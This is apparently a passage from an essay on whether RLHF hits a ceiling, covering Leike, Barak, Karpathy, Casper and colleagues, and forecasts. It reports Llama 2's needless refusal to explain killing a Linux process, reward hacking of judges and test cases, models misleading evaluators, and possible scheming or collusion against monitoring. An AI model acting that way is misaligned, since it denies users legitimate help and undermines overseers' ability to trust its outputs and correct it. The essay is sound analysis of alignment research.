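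Leike proposed using a second model to point out possible flaws, because checking a reported bug is easier than finding one. At the time he could show only a modest benefit, from an experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries. He hoped for a stronger effect later, and CriticGPT provided one the next year. He also foresaw a problem that CriticGPT doesn't solve, which is that a model able to identify the tasks its overseers can't check could misbehave on those tasks without being caught.

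Leike, now at Anthropic, has become more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he recalls worrying in early 2025 about whether developers could keep models aligned while scaling up reinforcement learning. He says the internal memo he wrote about it "didn't age well". His evidence is automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better on these than Anthropic's models from four months earlier, and Opus 4.5 did better still.

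But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Anthropic made little progress on supervising hard tasks without clear-cut answers, even though its oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess is that the tasks Anthropic has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. In an April 2026 post on X, he still described the fuzzier problems in alignment research as ones where humans can give only weak supervision.

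Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks models have already passed the point that worried Leike. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that reliable human supervision is arguably no longer enough to make models safe, yet alignment keeps improving. He adds that the field has avoided a plateau "as RLHF runs out of steam". He links this to the lack of significant scheming or collusion among models, which lets developers use one model to monitor another, but warns that this could change.

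Barak and Leike disagree about whether anyone has tested Leike's prediction of a plateau. If Barak is right, models kept improving after people could no longer supervise them reliably, whereas Leike thinks the difficult part hasn't started. In either case, developers had already added AI supervision, as Leike recommended in 2023, so the improvement doesn't show that human preferences alone would have been enough to produce it.

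### Karpathy's comparison with Go

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, objects to using human preferences as the reward. In August 2024 he compared RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. AlphaGo learned from whether it won. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities* explains that if DeepMind had used RLHF, people would have compared board positions, and about 100,000 of their choices would have trained a reward model to imitate this "vibe check". The program would then have learned to reach positions that look good to people, whether or not they lead to a win.

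Karpathy also argued that reinforcement learning could be a breakthrough for language models if the rewards were objective. That came true within about a year in fields with checkable answers. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* attributes most of that year's progress in capabilities to training on verifiable rewards. But according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, he came to doubt that reinforcement learning was the right way to train language models in the long run.

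His prediction about AI judges was too pessimistic. In October 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a policy trained against such a judge will almost certainly find answers that fool it, so the training might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, HealthBench scores rose for about 200 steps under a weak judge and about 300 under a strong one. The policy learned to fool the weak judge, as he expected, but only after improving for roughly ten times as long as he predicted. The comparison is rough because experiments differ in how much training one step involves.

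The analogy with Go also fits some tasks better than others. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's RLHF Book course describes developers using preferences when there is no right answer, such as when deciding which of two poems is better. For a poem, readers' reactions are a large part of what training is meant to improve. A preference reward is a much worse substitute for the real goal when a wrong answer can please people as much as a correct one.

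### Fundamental and tractable limits

In 2023, Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF into two groups in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a problem tractable if better RLHF methods could solve it, and fundamental if a full solution would require adding something to RLHF or replacing it. Several of their labels concern the peak:

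| Problem | Label in 2023 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make simple mistakes because they lack time or care | Tractable | Majority votes and some forms of AI help made fact-checkers more accurate |
| Reward models generalize badly even from correct labels | Tractable | Larger and more varied reward models raised the peak, but errors remained |
| People can't judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Critiques and debate helped on questions with known answers |
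| Models can mislead the people who judge them | Fundamental | Wen and colleagues observed this after ordinary preference training |
| Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Fundamental | Most long runs showed it, though theory allows exceptions |

The labels have held up fairly well, though one version of the three-answer example showed that the last one is too strong as a general law. Casper and colleagues don't use "fundamental" to mean "hopeless". Critiques and debate add something to RLHF, so their successes are compatible with the classification.

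### Compute and careful practice

People who expect robustness to grow with compute can cite Gao and colleagues' smooth curves, in which the peak rose with every increase in the reward model's size. Later experiments, including Hou and colleagues', mostly support this expectation, but they don't suggest that robustness grows quickly.

Compute doesn't help with rater error. In their 2022 summary, Gao and colleagues suggest that most of the difficulty of specifying the right goal may come from the mismatch between people's judgements and their intentions.

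Lambert is optimistic for a more practical reason. He agrees that optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it, but he thinks developers have learned to stop well short of that and get useful improvements. Around 2023, critics dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer", meaning it changed how answers looked without adding ability. Some early results supported them. Qwen's 2023 technical report found that DPO made people like the model's answers more while its benchmark scores fell. Llama 2 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a standard way of stopping a program.

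According to Lambert, later open models avoided this trade-off. The DPO stage of Tülu 3 improved maths, coding and instruction-following as well as chat, and the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 reported similarly broad gains. This is good evidence that a preference stage can still help a modern assistant, but it doesn't show what a longer stage would do, because it only compares each model before the stage and after a length of training that its developers chose.

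For the final Olmo 3 model, the developers chose a version with higher maths, coding and reasoning scores over the versions that did best on chat tests with AI judges. They evidently thought that the highest available chat score wasn't worth lower scores in other skills.

### Two readings of the move to other rewards

Karpathy's review describes RLHF as a relatively short stage that needs little computation. Training on verifiable rewards can run much longer, and it used computing power that labs had intended for pretraining.

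One reading is that laboratories couldn't run preference training for long without reward hacking, so they put their computing power into training on rewards that could withstand more optimization. Shen and colleagues' results fit this reading, since models kept improving for longer on mechanically checked tasks than on tasks with preference-based rewards.

The other possible explanation is that verifiable rewards offered a better return. Suppose another month of preference training would add one point to an assistant's quality, and a month of training on verifiable rewards would add five. A laboratory would choose verifiable rewards even though preference training still worked. Karpathy's review mentions their high capability per dollar. In April 2026, in remarks that Willison discusses, Karpathy said that fields such as coding progress quickly because their rewards are verifiable and because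 their commercial value attracts developers' attention. Only the first of these reasons is related to reward hacking.

The two readings differ on whether extra preference training would still help if it were free. A change in spending is consistent with either, and the open recipes show only that a short preference stage is still worth having. A fixed preference reward probably does have a ceiling, because so many experiments have found a peak, but commercial returns could explain much of the change in spending even without one.

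Karpathy overstates the contrast with preference rewards when he calls verifiable rewards "non-gameable", since Leike notes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often hacked test cases. The spread of rubric rewards also makes it less clear that preference training has hit a ceiling. Developers wouldn't need rubrics if they had given up on tasks without a checkable answer. They seem to think assistants can still improve on these tasks, but want a more specific reward than which answer a rater liked.

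Verifiable rewards haven't settled whether assistants can keep improving at tasks that are hard to verify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is 90% sure that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, but in the interview quoted in Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, his main long-term doubt is about such tasks, such as writing a novel.

### Forecasts with thresholds and dates

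Many predictions in this area are too vague to score. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, for example, Sebastian Raschka expected even more focus on verifiable rewards in 2026, which is plausible, but he didn't specify how much more.

The forecasts below are more specific. Each applies to the first suitable experiment or set of releases published by the deadline and is void if none is published. The probabilities are rough judgements based on the evidence so far.

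1. **Ensembles, by the end of 2027.** Researchers train policies against an ensemble of at least five reward models with shared pretraining, and against one model with the same total number of parameters. The single model produces the higher peak in gold reward. Probability: 65%.
2. **AI judges, by the end of 2027.** Researchers train a policy for at least 1,000 steps with an AI judge as the only source of reward, and human experts rate versions from throughout the run. The final version keeps at least 90% of the highest gain over the starting model. Probability: 35%.
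3. **Open recipes, by the end of 2027.** Of the first five open assistants released that year with results for each stage of training, at least three have a preference stage that raised their average score on maths and coding. Probability: 70%.
4. **Human raters, by the end of 2028.** Researchers repeat Wen and colleagues' experiment with a model released in 2026 or later and give evaluators enough time to read everything. Preference training still raises the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept by at least 10 percentage points. Probability: 45%.
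5. **Fresh feedback, by the end of 2028.** Researchers run eight rounds of preference training with new human comparisons in each and stop every round near its peak. Independent experts find that the last four rounds add at least half as much quality as the first four. Probability: 30%.
6. **A fixed reward model, by the end of 2028.** Researchers train a policy against an improved but fixed preference reward model, without a KL penalty, to ten times the KL divergence at which an ordinary reward model of the same size peaks. Human experts find no decline in quality. Probability: 10%.
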